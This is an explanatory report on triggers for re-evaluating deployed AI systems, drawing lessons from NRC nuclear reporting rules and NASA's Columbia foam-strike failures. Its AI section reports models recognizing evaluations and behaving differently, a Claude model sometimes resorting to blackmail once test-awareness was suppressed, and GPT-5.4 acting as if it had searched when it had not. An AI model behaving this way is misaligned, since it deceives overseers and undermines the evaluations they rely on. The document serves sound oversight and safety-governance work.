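# When an AI system leaves the conditions it was tested in: triggers for reassessment

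## What an evaluation covers and what a reassessment trigger does

A safety evaluation of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a set of tests that a developer or an outside assessor uses to judge how the system is likely to behave in use. Testers give the system prompts or tasks, score its output, and look for dangerous abilities and unwanted behavior. The developer then decides whether to release the system, and with which safeguards. That decision rests on the evaluated conditions, which are the range of uses, tools, users, task lengths and surroundings that the evaluation covered.

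After release, a system can leave that range gradually or suddenly. A reassessment trigger is a rule stating which observation obliges someone to review the system's safety again, and by when. Many triggers also require a notification, meaning a report to a regulator or other responsible body within a set time. Some industries have had such rules for decades. US nuclear regulation, for instance, obliges operators to report certain "unanalyzed conditions", states of a plant that its safety analysis did not cover. The equivalents for general-purpose AI are newer and vaguer. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a study of what AI companies disclose about changes after release, notes that governance frameworks often refer to "material" or "substantial" change without making clear when a new evaluation is due.

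### Why a result holds only for the conditions tested

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats a safety evaluation as an inference from test performance to behavior under conditions outside the test. The inference needs enough test cases to separate a real difference from chance, test inputs that represent the inputs in deployment, and some assurance that a pass reflects a general property of the model rather than familiarity with the test items. Adding more prompts of the same kind helps only with the first requirement, so a developer can run a million more and still learn nothing about a kind of use that the prompts leave out.

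*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a self-driving car whose test data contain very little snow and whose owner drives only in a snowy region. If a share *s* of trips takes place in snow, the overall failure rate is *s* × (failure rate in snow) + (1 − *s*) × (failure rate in clear weather). Suppose, using invented numbers, that the car fails on 1 snowy trip in 10 and on 1 clear trip in 10,000. If 1% of test trips are in snow, the evaluation yields a failure rate of about 0.11%. If 95% of the owner's trips are in snow, the same car has a failure rate of about 9.5%, more than eighty times higher.

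OpenAI has measured a version of this gap on its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, had a new model write the next reply, and counted the misbehavior to forecast how often it would occur after release. They then compared the forecasts with what the new model did in live use. Forecasts were off by an average factor of 1.75 when based on recent conversations and 2.44 when based on a public collection of 2023–2024 conversations. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in predicting how often it would use the browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, and the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system,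 and much less to shifts in what users asked. Any statement of the conditions an evaluation covered should therefore describe the system the model ran in as well as the prompts.

### What can change while the model stays the same

New weights, the numbers a model learns in training, usually mean a new version and a new round of tests. But much of a model's behavior depends on things other than its weights. Abraham and Bucknall list system prompts (standing instructions that precede the user's own), safety classifiers, tool access, routing between models and the computing budget per answer. They find that current governance frameworks focus mainly on the model itself. None of the nine developers in their sample published enough for an outsider to verify that the model on offer is the one described in the safety documentation.

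Tools and permissions matter most directly because they determine what a mistake can do. An assistant that drafts emails poses a different risk once it can send them. Users, as well as developers, can change these conditions. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, by default asks the user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions waived all approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests that they supervise it differently, not simply less. A test with step-by-step approval would not cover this style of supervision.

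In the same data, the longest stretches of unattended work in Claude Code, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users and product changes drove part of it. Long runs have their own failure modes. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that a sequence of steps can have an unacceptable result even when each step looks fine alone.

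The number of interacting agents is another variable. Anthropic notes that many of the most sophisticated agents of 2025 worked in a single conversational thread, whereas by February 2026 there were multi-agent systems that ran for hours. Some failures can happen only when agents interact. For example, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* includes a test for agents that carry out unauthorized requests from other agents.

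The product around a model can also change the model's measured safety. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models through four safety benchmarks, once directly and once inside each of three scaffolds, the software that turns a bare model into an agent or application. Two scaffolds made almost no difference on average. The third, which splits a task into pieces, sends each piece to a separate call of the model and merges the answers, lowered measured safety by 7.3 percentage points. The effect varied widely between models. On the same questions about flattering the user, Claude Opus 4.6 did 16.8 points worse in that scaffold and Llama 4 did 18.8 points better. Part of this is probably a measurement artifact, because the splitting step strips out the multiple-choice options, and question format alone moves scores by about 5 to 20 points. The old score still no longer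 describes the new product, whether the change was in the model's conduct or in the measurement.

The last two conditions on the list are who uses the system and how much computing effort it spends, and Gringras cites earlier work on both. All five models that one benchmark could test gave less information when a patient asked about a clinical case than when a physician presented the same case. A developer that tests with professionals and then opens the product to the public has therefore left its evaluated conditions. A study of 13 models found that longer chains of reasoning before the answer reduced safety, and a provider can lengthen these chains by changing a setting.

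### Models that recognize a test

Every evaluation differs from ordinary use in that it is a test. Models increasingly detect this, and doing so can change their behavior.

In the most recent result, OpenAI researchers compared six models on a test of whether they respect warnings with similar real cases from logs of Codex, the company's coding tool. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, counterintuitively, all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being in a test in 57.0–83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6–23.5% of real ones. They succeeded in 61.3% of runs where they guessed the test's aim correctly, but in only 22.8% of runs where they took it for a test of resistance to malicious planted instructions, presumably because a model on the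 lookout for planted text may dismiss a genuine warning as more of it. The test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models is a small sample.

Test recognition can also make an evaluation understate misbehavior. NDTV's *AI Behaved Well Until Scientists Made It Think Nobody Was Watching* covers an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. When researchers switched off internal patterns linked to ideas such as "fake" and "fictional", the model sometimes did. Because errors occur in both directions, no fixed discount on test scores will correct for test recognition. The tests are still of some use for comparing models, since OpenAI found that models with better test scores also tended to do better in live use. They are less reliable for predicting how often a given model will misbehave, and a trigger based on observations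 of live use can partly compensate for this.

### Three kinds of trigger

Suppose a developer has evaluated a coding agent on runs of up to one hour without human input, and the product team now proposes raising the limit to eight hours. A change-based trigger fires when someone plans or makes a change to the system or its use, so it fires at the proposal, before the longer runs reach any customer.

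Now suppose the team proposes no change, but customers write scripts that restart the agent whenever it stops. By May, the logs show continuous runs of six hours. A change-based trigger does not fire, because no one at the developer has changed anything. A condition-based trigger fires in May, because it depends only on whether operating conditions have left the evaluated range. In July, an agent five hours into a run deletes a customer's records. An incident-based trigger, which fires after harm or a near miss, fires then, two months after the longer runs appeared in the logs.

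The Claude Code figures suggest that the May scenario is realistic, since users' habits changed both permissions and run lengths. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots and other physical AI systems, makes the general point that "a deployment claim can lapse without an obvious failure". Waiting for a failure before reassessing can therefore mean operating for some time on a safety judgment that no longer applies.

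Incident-based triggers are still necessary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that testing before deployment cannot anticipate every failure, and some failures will occur well inside the evaluated range, where condition-based triggers do not fire. OpenAI relied on incidents when its long-running model behaved in ways that existing evaluations had not captured. It paused internal access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and restored limited access. Internal use under observation limited the harm from these incidents, which cannot be assured in a public release.

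### The six parts of a complete trigger

If a trigger omits any of the parts below, someone will have to improvise that part under pressure. The right-hand column continues the coding agent example with invented values.

| Part | What to specify | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | What someone measures, and where | Length of each unattended run, from the developer's logs |
| Bound | The edge of the evaluated range | One hour |
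| Significance test | Which departures are large enough to matter for safety | More than 1% of a week's runs exceed the bound, or any run over two hours can alter live systems |
| Decision-maker | Who rules on whether the departure matters | A safety reviewer outside the product team |
| Deadline | Time allowed for notification and for review | Three days to notify, thirty to review |
| Action | What has to happen, including in the meantime | Cap runs at one hour until tests of longer runs are complete |

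Deployed systems can be hard to observe. Anthropic can follow a whole session in Claude Code, its own product, but it can't reliably link separate requests from customers who build their own agents on its models. A trigger based on run length would therefore work in Claude Code but not for those customers' agents. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, reports that practitioners at workshops held by a US government center in 2025 repeatedly asked for more guidance on monitoring deployed systems.

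The bound depends on the developer having written down what the evaluation covered. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes an "evaluation contract" that defines the scope of a claim. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, can serve the same purpose. The choice of statistic also matters. In Claude Code, the median stretch of work stayed between 40 and 55 seconds while the longest stretches nearly doubled, so a bound on the median would not have detected the change.

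Without a test for which changes are significant, every software patch would trigger a review. One practitioner quoted in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) warned against reassessment after each minor change, and the robotics framework accepts targeted tests for small changes and requires a renewed evaluation for large ones. The danger is that small changes add up. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that a model can gain tools, further training and connections to other systems without any reassessment if the company labels each step immaterial. Measuring each change against the last evaluation rather than the previous step prevents most of this. The same paper finds that under both EU and US frameworks, the company itself decides what counts as material. The company usually knows the system best, but it also bears the burden if a review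 is found to be due. That is a reason to give the decision to someone outside the team that wants the change.

A reassessment trigger should set both a deadline for the review and a limit on the system until the review is done. A thirty-day review is of little use if the system runs unrestricted for those thirty days. An interim limit, such as the one-hour cap, lets reviewers take the time they need.

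### Missed departures and false alerts

A trigger can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to fire when a departure matters for safety (a missed departure), or it can fire and a review then finds no such departure (a false alert).

Reducing false alerts means missing more of the departures that matter, because the monitored quantity is only a proxy for danger. One agent may run harmlessly for three hours because it is waiting on slow software, while another may cause damage after seventy minutes. Suppose that 1,000 runs in a week exceed the one-hour bound and that 20 of them matter for safety. A significance threshold of two hours might flag 300 runs, including 18 of the 20. A threshold of four hours might flag 60, including 11. The four-hour threshold would produce 233 fewer false alerts but miss seven more of the runs that matter.

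Better observation can reduce both errors at once. A test that combines run length with permission to alter live systems will separate the two groups more cleanly than run length alone. OpenAI took this approach with a monitor that follows an agent's whole course of action and can pause it. If the alarm was false, the user may let the work continue. The first version was deliberately conservative, and OpenAI has since tuned it to interrupt less, in its words "without weakening the safeguards". The company published no rate for either error, so outsiders cannot check how well it succeeded.

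False alerts add to the alert load, the number of alerts that reviewers must handle in a given time, and reviewers see the extra work every week. A missed departure, however, may do no visible harm for months. Reviewers who can adjust the significance test on their own will therefore tend to face steady pressure to make it less sensitive. Keeping a written record of each adjustment, along with a sample of unflagged runs for comparison, takes little effort and can help them notice when the test has started to miss too much.

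## Nuclear plants in an "unanalyzed condition"

Operators of US nuclear power plants have had a condition-based reporting trigger for more than forty years. If a plant enters an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades safety, the operator must notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) within eight hours, even if nothing has gone wrong. The NRC has revised its reporting rules several times, partly to cut reports of little value, and each revision changed the balance between false alerts and missed departures from analyzed conditions.

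### From discovery to written report

Before a plant may run, its owner must show the NRC how the plant would respond to a set of postulated accidents, such as a break in a coolant pipe. These analyses rest on assumptions about the plant, for instance that at least one of two emergency pumps will start, or that a fire in one room cannot reach the cables in the next. If an assumption turns out to be false and no other analysis covers the resulting state, the plant is in an unanalyzed condition.

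Section 50.72 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 50.72) sets out the duty to notify. Paragraph (b)(3)(ii)(A) applies when the plant, including its principal safety barriers, is "seriously degraded", and paragraph (b)(3)(ii)(B) applies when the plant is in "an unanalyzed condition that significantly degrades plant safety". The NRC's *Event Report Guidelines*, a September 2024 supplement to the longer manual NUREG-1022, explain how to apply both provisions. Operators can follow the guidelines to comply, but only the regulation is binding.

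Suppose an engineer finds that the control cables of two supposedly independent cooling systems run through the same unprotected duct. The operator first judges whether the safety analysis covers this layout and, if not, whether the layout significantly degrades safety. If it does, the operator has eight hours from discovery to notify the NRC's Headquarters Operations Center. Furstenau (2024), then the NRC's acting executive director for operations, writes in *Proposed Rule* that staff enter the notice in a database, email it to colleagues who need to know, and normally post it on the agency's public website by the next business day. A separate rule, 10 CFR 50.73, requires a written licensee event report within 60 days of discovery. If further analysis shows that the plant was never in a reportable condition, the operator can retract the notice.

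Operators must also report a condition to the NRC if they discover that it existed at any time in the previous three years, even if it has since ended. This can include a fault that someone repaired without recognizing its importance.

Restrictions on the plant come from the technical specifications, not from the notice. These specifications are the part of the operating license that lists which equipment must work and how long the plant may run without it. 10 CFR 50.72 therefore lacks one of the six parts of a complete trigger, the interim action. It also sets a deadline for notification but none for the operator's own review, a gap that became more important in 2024.

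### What "significantly" leaves out

When the NRC rewrote its reporting rules in 1983, it explained why the trigger needed a significance test. At any moment a large plant has some equipment out of service for testing, maintenance or repair. A trivial fault can then leave two unrelated safety components unavailable at once. If the safety analysis doesn't cover that pair, the plant is technically in an unanalyzed condition. Operators who read the rule literally would have had to send notices almost continuously.

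The Commission therefore excluded "minor variations in individual parameters, or … problems concerning single pieces of equipment". Operators should report simultaneous faults only if the components are functionally related or the faults significantly compromise safety. They may use engineering judgment and experience to decide whether an unanalyzed condition existed.

The NRC guidelines give five examples that show where the line falls:

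- Pockets of gas or steam in the cooling system could prevent it from removing enough heat from the reactor core. The operator need not report them if an earlier analysis found such pockets harmless.
- Similar pockets in the lines that feed instruments could give operators a false picture of the plant.
- A system that must keep working after any single component fails turns out not to meet that standard.
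- Missing fire barriers leave too little separation between the duplicate sets of equipment that can shut the reactor down. If one set has lost its fire wrap but the other sits in a different fire area, the operator need not report.
- Several functionally related components, perhaps in different systems, are out of service together and could prevent a safety function.

Each of these examples depends on whether the plant has lost, or could lose, something the safety analysis relies on, and none of them contains a number. The two fire-barrier cases may involve the same amount of missing material, yet only one removes the protection. A significance test like this can cover situations that nobody listed in advance, which suits a rule about unanalyzed conditions. It also leaves room for disagreement, and the operator makes the first judgment.

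Branch (A) requires less judgment because engineers already have limits for many barriers. In one of the guidelines' cases, six flanges on a reactor vessel were leaking, and corrosion had eaten away about half of one half-ring that held a flange in place. The event was reportable because the defect failed an engineering code's acceptance standards. If a safety case contains a measured limit, a trigger can use it directly. Branch (B) covers states that may have no such limit.

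The guidelines also exclude normal and expected wear, as well as shared dependencies that result naturally from the approved design. The original review already took these into account.

### How the NRC narrowed its rules

The NRC created the notification rule in February 1980, eleven months after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant. Operators at first had one hour to report any of 12 types of significant event, according to the NRC's *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*. Amendments in 1983, 1992 and 2000 separated emergencies from other events, removed several categories, and sorted the remaining nonemergency events into groups with deadlines of one, four and eight hours.

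Until 2000, operators also had to report any condition "outside the design basis", meaning outside the functions and limits to which engineers had designed the plant. They had to report it whether or not it was significant for safety. In its 2000 rule, the NRC dropped this requirement and relied on the unanalyzed-condition requirement to catch departures that were important for safety. It also replaced the word "affects" with "degrades", so that a condition has to make safety worse, not just have some bearing on it.

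The drawback of that choice is harder to see than the benefit. Small departures from the design basis can be an early sign that a plant no longer matches its documentation. After 2000, this rule no longer required plants to report them to the NRC, so inspectors or the plant's own staff had to notice the pattern.

In August 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked the NRC to go much further and abolish all nonemergency notices under 10 CFR 50.72. Much of the information also arrives in writing, which supported its case. According to the NRC's summary of comments in the Federal Register (2021), several industry commenters named the written event reports among their primary sources of operating experience. A report after 60 days may be enough for learning from other plants, so an eight-hour notice is worthwhile only if the NRC might need to act before the written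 report arrives.

In 2021 the Commission agreed to consider a narrower change, provided that staff did not shift the work of gathering and verifying information onto resident inspectors, the NRC employees stationed at plants. Staff were also to stop if the costs outweighed the benefits or if the agency would lose too much awareness of events. In June 2024 the staff proposed to keep the unanalyzed-condition notice but drop notices that were unimportant to safety, did not call for prompt NRC action, or duplicated information available elsewhere.

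The table shows the result. The frequencies come from the NRC analysis and use notices from 2000 through 2022.

| Ground for a nonemergency notice | Deadline | Notices per operating unit a year | 2024 staff proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanalyzed condition | 8 hours | 0.262 | Keep |
| Degraded condition | 8 hours | 0.138 | Keep |
| Reactor protection system actuation | 4 hours | 0.466 | Keep |
| Shutdown that the technical specifications require | 4 hours | 0.171 | Keep |
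| Deviation from the technical specifications | 1 hour | 0.005 | Keep |
| Loss of emergency assessment, communications or response capability | 8 hours | 0.778 | Drop |
| Condition that could have prevented a safety function (four subcategories) | 8 hours | 0.743 | Drop |
| News release or notice to another agency | 4 hours | 0.527 | Drop |
| Valid actuation of certain safety systems | 8 hours | 0.478 | Drop |
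| Emergency core cooling discharge | 4 hours | 0.045 | Drop |
| Transport of a contaminated person to a hospital | 8 hours | 0.032 | Drop |

The six grounds that staff wanted to drop account for 2.6 of the 3.6 notices per unit a year, or about 71%.

Some NRC staff objected. One employee filed a formal nonconcurrence, arguing that the change reduced openness and would in practice shift work to the resident inspectors, which the Commission had forbidden. Another suggested keeping the notices about safety functions and safety-system actuations but giving operators longer than eight hours to submit them. Furstenau acknowledged that headquarters and the public would learn of some events later, and that those events would no longer appear on the public website, but he argued that routine inspections and written reports would keep the agency well enough informed.

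The case for relying on inspections has since weakened. NRC staff have recommended changes to the inspection program that, with others already approved, would cut annual inspection hours from 2,018 to 1,245, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*. Staff would move the most risk-significant checks into other inspections, so the loss of information could be smaller than the 38% cut in hours. But with fewer hours, inspections are a less reliable substitute for requiring the operator to send a notice.

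When several related components are out of service in a way that could prevent a safety function, the event currently falls under both the unanalyzed-condition branch and the safety-function notice. If the NRC drops the safety-function notice, as proposed, an eight-hour report of such an event may depend entirely on whether the operator considers the condition unanalyzed and significant.

NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) shows that by February 2026 the agency had closed the 2024 proposal's docket and merged the proposal into a larger rulemaking on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight. The merged rule is part of the NRC's response to Executive Order 14300, in which President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the agency's regulations in May 2025. As of February, staff expected to publish the proposed rule in May 2026 and the final one in November. An April schedule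 from the Health Physics Society (HPS, 2026) gave a planned release date of June 5.

*NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that the NRC unveiled a proposed overhaul of its reactor licensing and oversight regulations on September 11. The overhaul would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants, according to *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026). The proposal may be the merged rule, but this is unconfirmed, as is its effect on event notices. The eight-hour reporting duty remains in force unless a final rule changes it.

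### About 25 notices a year, some of them retracted

Each reactor averages 0.262 notices of an unanalyzed condition a year, or about one every four years. The United States has about 94 operating reactors, so the total is roughly 25 notices a year, or one every two weeks. This is a small alert load for a regulator with a permanently staffed operations center.

The true number of significant unanalyzed conditions is lower, because the NRC staff deliberately included notices that operators later retracted. Operators spend time on a notice whether or not it stands. The staff also wrote that retraction rates had fallen in recent years, but only for the categories they proposed to drop. That trend may not apply to unanalyzed conditions, where the need for further analysis makes early notices particularly prone to retraction. If operators retracted one notice in five, about 20 a year would stand,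 and if they retracted half, only 12 or 13 would. These rates are hypothetical, but they show how much the count of real departures depends on the retraction rate, which the average doesn't show.

A 23-year average may also overstate current reporting. For 2017–2022, staff used a rate of 2.3 nonemergency notices of all kinds per unit per year, while the longer-run averages for each category add up to 3.6. Part of the difference may arise because one event can count in several categories.

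The paperwork for these notices costs little. NRC staff estimated that dropping the six grounds would save operators about $4.0 million over the remaining life of the fleet. That would avoid roughly 3,700 notices, so the saving is about $1,080 per notice, or some eight hours of work at the staff's rate of $129 an hour. If an unanalyzed-condition notice takes about as long, the industry would spend some 200 hours a year on all 25. These figures cover writing and submitting notices, not the engineering work of finding out whether a condition is dangerous.

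### When the eight hours begin

The time limit for notifying the NRC starts at "discovery", and the 2024 guidelines changed what can count as discovery. The NRC had reviewed data on submitted and retracted notices and met with industry and other interested parties in August 2023. It concluded that starting the time limit when a condition occurs could lead to extra notices and retractions, placing an unwarranted burden on the NRC and industry.

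Discovery now has two possible meanings. If a reportable condition is apparent when it occurs or when someone finds it, discovery is that moment. If the operator needs further evaluation to tell whether the condition exists, discovery is the moment when an evaluation confirms it.

Suppose an engineer notices a possible flaw at 9 a.m. on Monday. If the danger is plain, the notice is due by 5 p.m. that day. If the operator needs an evaluation, and it confirms the problem at noon on Friday, the notice is due by 8 p.m. that Friday. An evaluation that takes six weeks postpones the notice by six weeks. The 60-day period for the written report would also start when the evaluation confirms the problem, so that report could arrive more than three months after the engineer noticed the flaw. If the evaluation finds no reportable condition, this rule requires no notice.

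Two cases in the guidelines concern fuel rods, the thin metal tubes that hold the uranium and form the first barrier against the release of radioactive material. The NRC classed both under degraded barriers, branch (A), but the same definition of discovery applies to unanalyzed conditions.

In one case, operators had reason to think that fuel rods were failing during the first months of operation, and radioactivity data suggested that 6 to 12 had failed. After the reactor shut down at the end of the fuel cycle, radioactive iodine in the coolant rose from an average of 0.025 to 11.45 microcuries per milliliter. Inspectors then found about 300 rods with holes through the metal, and failed fuel in 136 of the 157 fuel assemblies (the bundles that hold the rods). Metal debris from repairs during the previous shutdown had lodged in the assemblies and worn the rods away. The event was reportable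 because the failures were widespread and far exceeded the expected number.

In the other case, the reactor was already in cold shutdown. Technicians were "sipping" the fuel, a test that looks for radioactive material escaping from individual assemblies. It confirmed 4 leaks and suggested 12 more. The operator notified the NRC after testing the 12 suspected assemblies only once, and it asked the fuel vendor for help. More testing found no additional failures, and the abnormal readings turned out to come from radioactive material trapped in deposits on the fuel. The event was not reportable, and under the 2024 definition the operator would not have needed to send a notice while the analysis was under way.

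The suspected leaks show the benefit of the new definition. The plant was shut down, the evidence was ambiguous, and an early notice would have given the NRC little it could act on. Waiting for a second test removed a false alert with almost no loss of safety.

The widespread failures are a harder case. While the reactor was running, the available data suggested at most 12 failed rods, but the inspection found about 25 times as many. Even if some failed after the estimate was made, an evaluation that relied on it could have been reassuring and delayed the notice until the shutdown. The later clock is riskier the longer the evaluation must wait for better evidence, and riskiest when the decisive evidence can't be collected until the plant stops.

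Critics can fairly object that a slow evaluation now delays the clock. The guidelines set no maximum time for an evaluation. The only check is that operators should carry it out in a manner "commensurate with the potential safety significance of the underlying issue". An inspector can argue that a particular evaluation took too long, but can't cite a missed deadline. Because evaluations with a negative result produce no notice, the public record will not show how many of them there were or how long they took.

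The main reply is that safeguards other than the notice keep the plant safe in the meantime. The technical specifications restrict operation when required equipment cannot do its job, whether or not a notice has been filed. Resident inspectors work on site, and other reporting rules may apply to the same event. If the danger is obvious, the time limit for reporting still starts immediately.

This reply is strong when the operator recognizes that equipment may not work. It is weaker in a case the guidelines describe, where an initial analysis gives a reasonable expectation that all the affected equipment will function, but a later analysis shows that the plant was in a reportable condition. The condition then counts as discovered only when the later analysis reaches that conclusion. Until then, the mistaken analysis gives the operator grounds both to keep running and not to notify, so the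 two protections fail together.

The NRC could address most of the problem with a small addition to the rule. It could set a time limit for evaluations, shorter for more serious suspicions, or require operators to keep a list of open evaluations that inspectors can see. Either change would prevent open-ended delays while keeping tentative findings out of the public notices. Any trigger whose deadline starts running only when an investigation ends would benefit from a similar addition, especially in an industry that has no resident inspectors and no license limiting operation during the investigation.

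### Planned changes under 10 CFR 50.59

The notification rule covers conditions that someone discovers. For planned changes, the NRC uses a separate trigger, 10 CFR 50.59, which sets out when the owner needs the agency's approval first. It applies to changes to the plant or its procedures, as well as to tests and experiments that the plant's safety analysis report does not describe.

An owner must apply for a license amendment if a change to the plant would alter the technical specifications. Otherwise, the owner checks the change against eight criteria and needs prior approval if it meets any of them. Four apply if the change would cause "more than a minimal increase" in the frequency or consequences of accidents, or in the likelihood or consequences of equipment malfunctions, that the safety analysis already covers. Two apply if the change could lead to a different type of accident, or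 a malfunction with a different result, from any that the analysis considered. The last two apply if the change would exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against radioactive release, or depart from the calculation methods in the safety analysis.

Suppose an owner wants to replace the analog controllers on two redundant pumps with digital ones that run identical software. Each new controller may be less likely to malfunction than the old one, but a single software fault could now stop both pumps at once. If the safety analysis assumed that the pumps fail independently, this is a malfunction with a different result, and the owner needs approval even if each controller is more reliable. The eight criteria are considerably more specific than the term "substantial modification" that the EU's AI Act relies on.

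If the change meets none of the criteria, the owner can go ahead without NRC approval but must keep a written evaluation and send the NRC a summary at least every two years. This spares routine maintenance from waiting for approval, but the owner makes the first judgment, as with unanalyzed conditions. A mistake can leave the plant in a state that nobody has analyzed. If someone later discovers that state and it significantly degrades safety, the operator must notify the NRC under 10 CFR 50.72. The condition-based trigger therefore serves partly to catch errors made under the change-based one.

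The rule does not stop small changes from adding up, because the owner compares each change with the updated safety analysis report rather than the last version the NRC reviewed. The updated report already includes earlier changes made under the same rule.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed two revisions to 10 CFR 50.59. Its *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* would let owners use quantitative risk results to show that a change causes no more than a minimal increase in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. These results come from models that combine the estimated frequencies of many faults and events. The regulation gives no number for "minimal", so a calculation could make decisions more consistent and easier for outsiders to check.

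A risk model counts only the failures its authors included. In the pump example, a model that treats the two digital controllers as independent would miss the shared software fault and produce a reassuringly low risk figure. The separate criteria for new types of accident and new malfunction results therefore matter, and the risk-number proposal does not cover them. Better numbers for familiar failures could improve the rule if the NRC keeps those criteria in full force. But if owners come to treat a low risk figure as an answer to all eight criteria, the rule will become weakest for the changes that differ most from what was analyzed before.

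The second revision would let owners change some calculation methods without NRC approval if they adopt an acceptable program for checking their models. Under the current rule, an owner who departs from a method in the safety analysis report may need approval, because a new method can make the safety margin look larger while the plant stays the same. The program would test whether the software solves its equations correctly, whether the results match reality, and how uncertain they are. The NRC would then review fewer individual methods and rely more on the quality of each owner's program.

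These revisions are part of a package of 17 measures, which Power Magazine calls the most visible step so far in carrying out the executive order. The NRC's chairman expects the final version at the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

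## Foam strikes on the space shuttle

US nuclear rules leave the first judgment about significance to the plant's operator. NASA left a similar judgment to the managers of its space shuttle program, who over two decades grew steadily more relaxed about foam breaking off the fuel tank and hitting the shuttle. On February 1, 2003, the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing all seven crew members. According to the investigators' executive summary, which Spaceflight Now reproduced, the physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the tank about 82 seconds after launch and broke open the heat shield on the front edge of the left wing.

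The crew rode in the orbiter, a winged craft attached to the side of a large external tank of very cold propellants. Foam on the tank stopped ice from forming. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), the original specifications did not allow the tank to shed debris that could endanger the crew or vehicle. They required the orbiter's heat shield to withstand only impacts below 0.006 foot-pounds, roughly the energy of a paper clip falling from a table. Foam strikes were therefore outside the conditions engineers had designed the shuttle for. On the first flight, in 1981, debris damage forced NASA to replace more than 300 heat shield tiles.

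### What "in-family" and "out-of-family" meant

NASA called a problem "in-family" if the program had "previously experienced, analyzed, and understood" it, and "out-of-family" if it was outside the expected range of performance or had never occurred before. A second sentence in the written definition of in-family weakened the requirement to analyze and understand a problem. Under that sentence, which did not repeat the requirement, managers could approve performance outside the limits as in-family if it had happened before.

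An out-of-family problem during a flight required a joint review by engineers from NASA and United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations. Standing procedures called for this group to become a "Tiger Team", with defined duties and direct supervision by program managers. An in-family problem still had to be reported but did not require this review.

A separate trigger applied after landing. If a control board of senior managers declared an "In-Flight Anomaly", a named part of NASA had to solve the problem, or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew, before the next launch. As written, this rule was stronger than the eight-hour notice at a nuclear plant, because NASA could not fly the shuttle again until the review was finished.

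### How foam became a maintenance matter

The largest pieces of foam came from the left "bipod ramp", a wedge, shaped by hand, where the orbiter's nose attached to the tank. The table lists four losses of foam from this ramp and two other cases that show how NASA's reasoning changed.

| Flight | Foam loss or damage | What NASA did |
|---|---|---|
| STS-7, June 1983 | 19-by-12-inch piece of the ramp | Closed the anomaly after repairing the orbiter, without correcting the cause |
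| STS-32R, January 1990 | Five holes in the tank's foam, the largest reaching into the ramp | Blamed trapped gas and made vent holes in the foam |
| STS-50, June 1992 | 26-by-10-inch piece of the ramp; largest area of tile damage up to then | One office called it an "accepted flight risk", another "not considered a flight or safety issue" |
| STS-56, April 1993 | Tile damage over a large area, from foam elsewhere on the tank | Closed the anomaly as "in-family" |
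| STS-87, November 1997 | 308 hits on the orbiter, 109 of them larger than an inch | Called the damage out-of-family, tried fixes over nine flights, then accepted the remaining risk |
| STS-112, October 2002 | 4-by-5-by-12-inch piece of the ramp | Declared no anomaly and assigned an "action" |

The ramp also shed foam in 1992 and 1994, but nobody noticed until the Board had NASA go back through its film.

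NASA closed the 1983 anomaly because it had repaired the tiles. After that, it increasingly asked whether technicians could repair the damage in time for the next flight, and less often why the tank was shedding foam. Orbiters returned with an average of 143 gouges in their tiles, and crews kept landing safely. By the early 1990s, NASA was calling foam a "turnaround" issue, meaning one of maintenance between flights.

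By STS-87, the standard of comparison had changed from the specification to past flights. Engineers judged the damage abnormal by comparing it with 71 earlier flights, and NASA closed the anomaly once foam loss had fallen to an "acceptable level", about the level of those flights. This kind of comparison can show that a problem is getting worse, but not that it was dangerous from the start.

Foam loss also poorly fit the program's definition of an "accepted risk", which required the circumstances behind the threat to be fully known and unlikely to recur. Foam loss is visible on 65 of the 79 missions with imagery. NASA did not fully understand the causes, according to the investigators' findings compiled by Spaceflight Now.

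### STS-112 and its slipping deadline

On October 7, 2002, a piece of foam from the bipod ramp struck one of the boosters during the launch of STS-112. NASA's photo analysts recommended classifying the event as an In-Flight Anomaly. The control board instead gave the external tank project an "action" to find the cause and propose a fix by December 5, although the next mission, STS-113, was scheduled for November 10. Managers later postponed the deadline until after the planned return of STS-107, Columbia's last flight, so two crews would fly before anyone had to explain why the foam had come off.

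NASA had flown with unresolved foam anomalies before, in 1992 and during the fixes that followed STS-87. After STS-112, for the first time, it classified a known foam loss from the ramp as an "action" rather than an anomaly. Program rules did not require launch reviews to discuss actions, and the review documents for STS-107 do not mention the unresolved loss.

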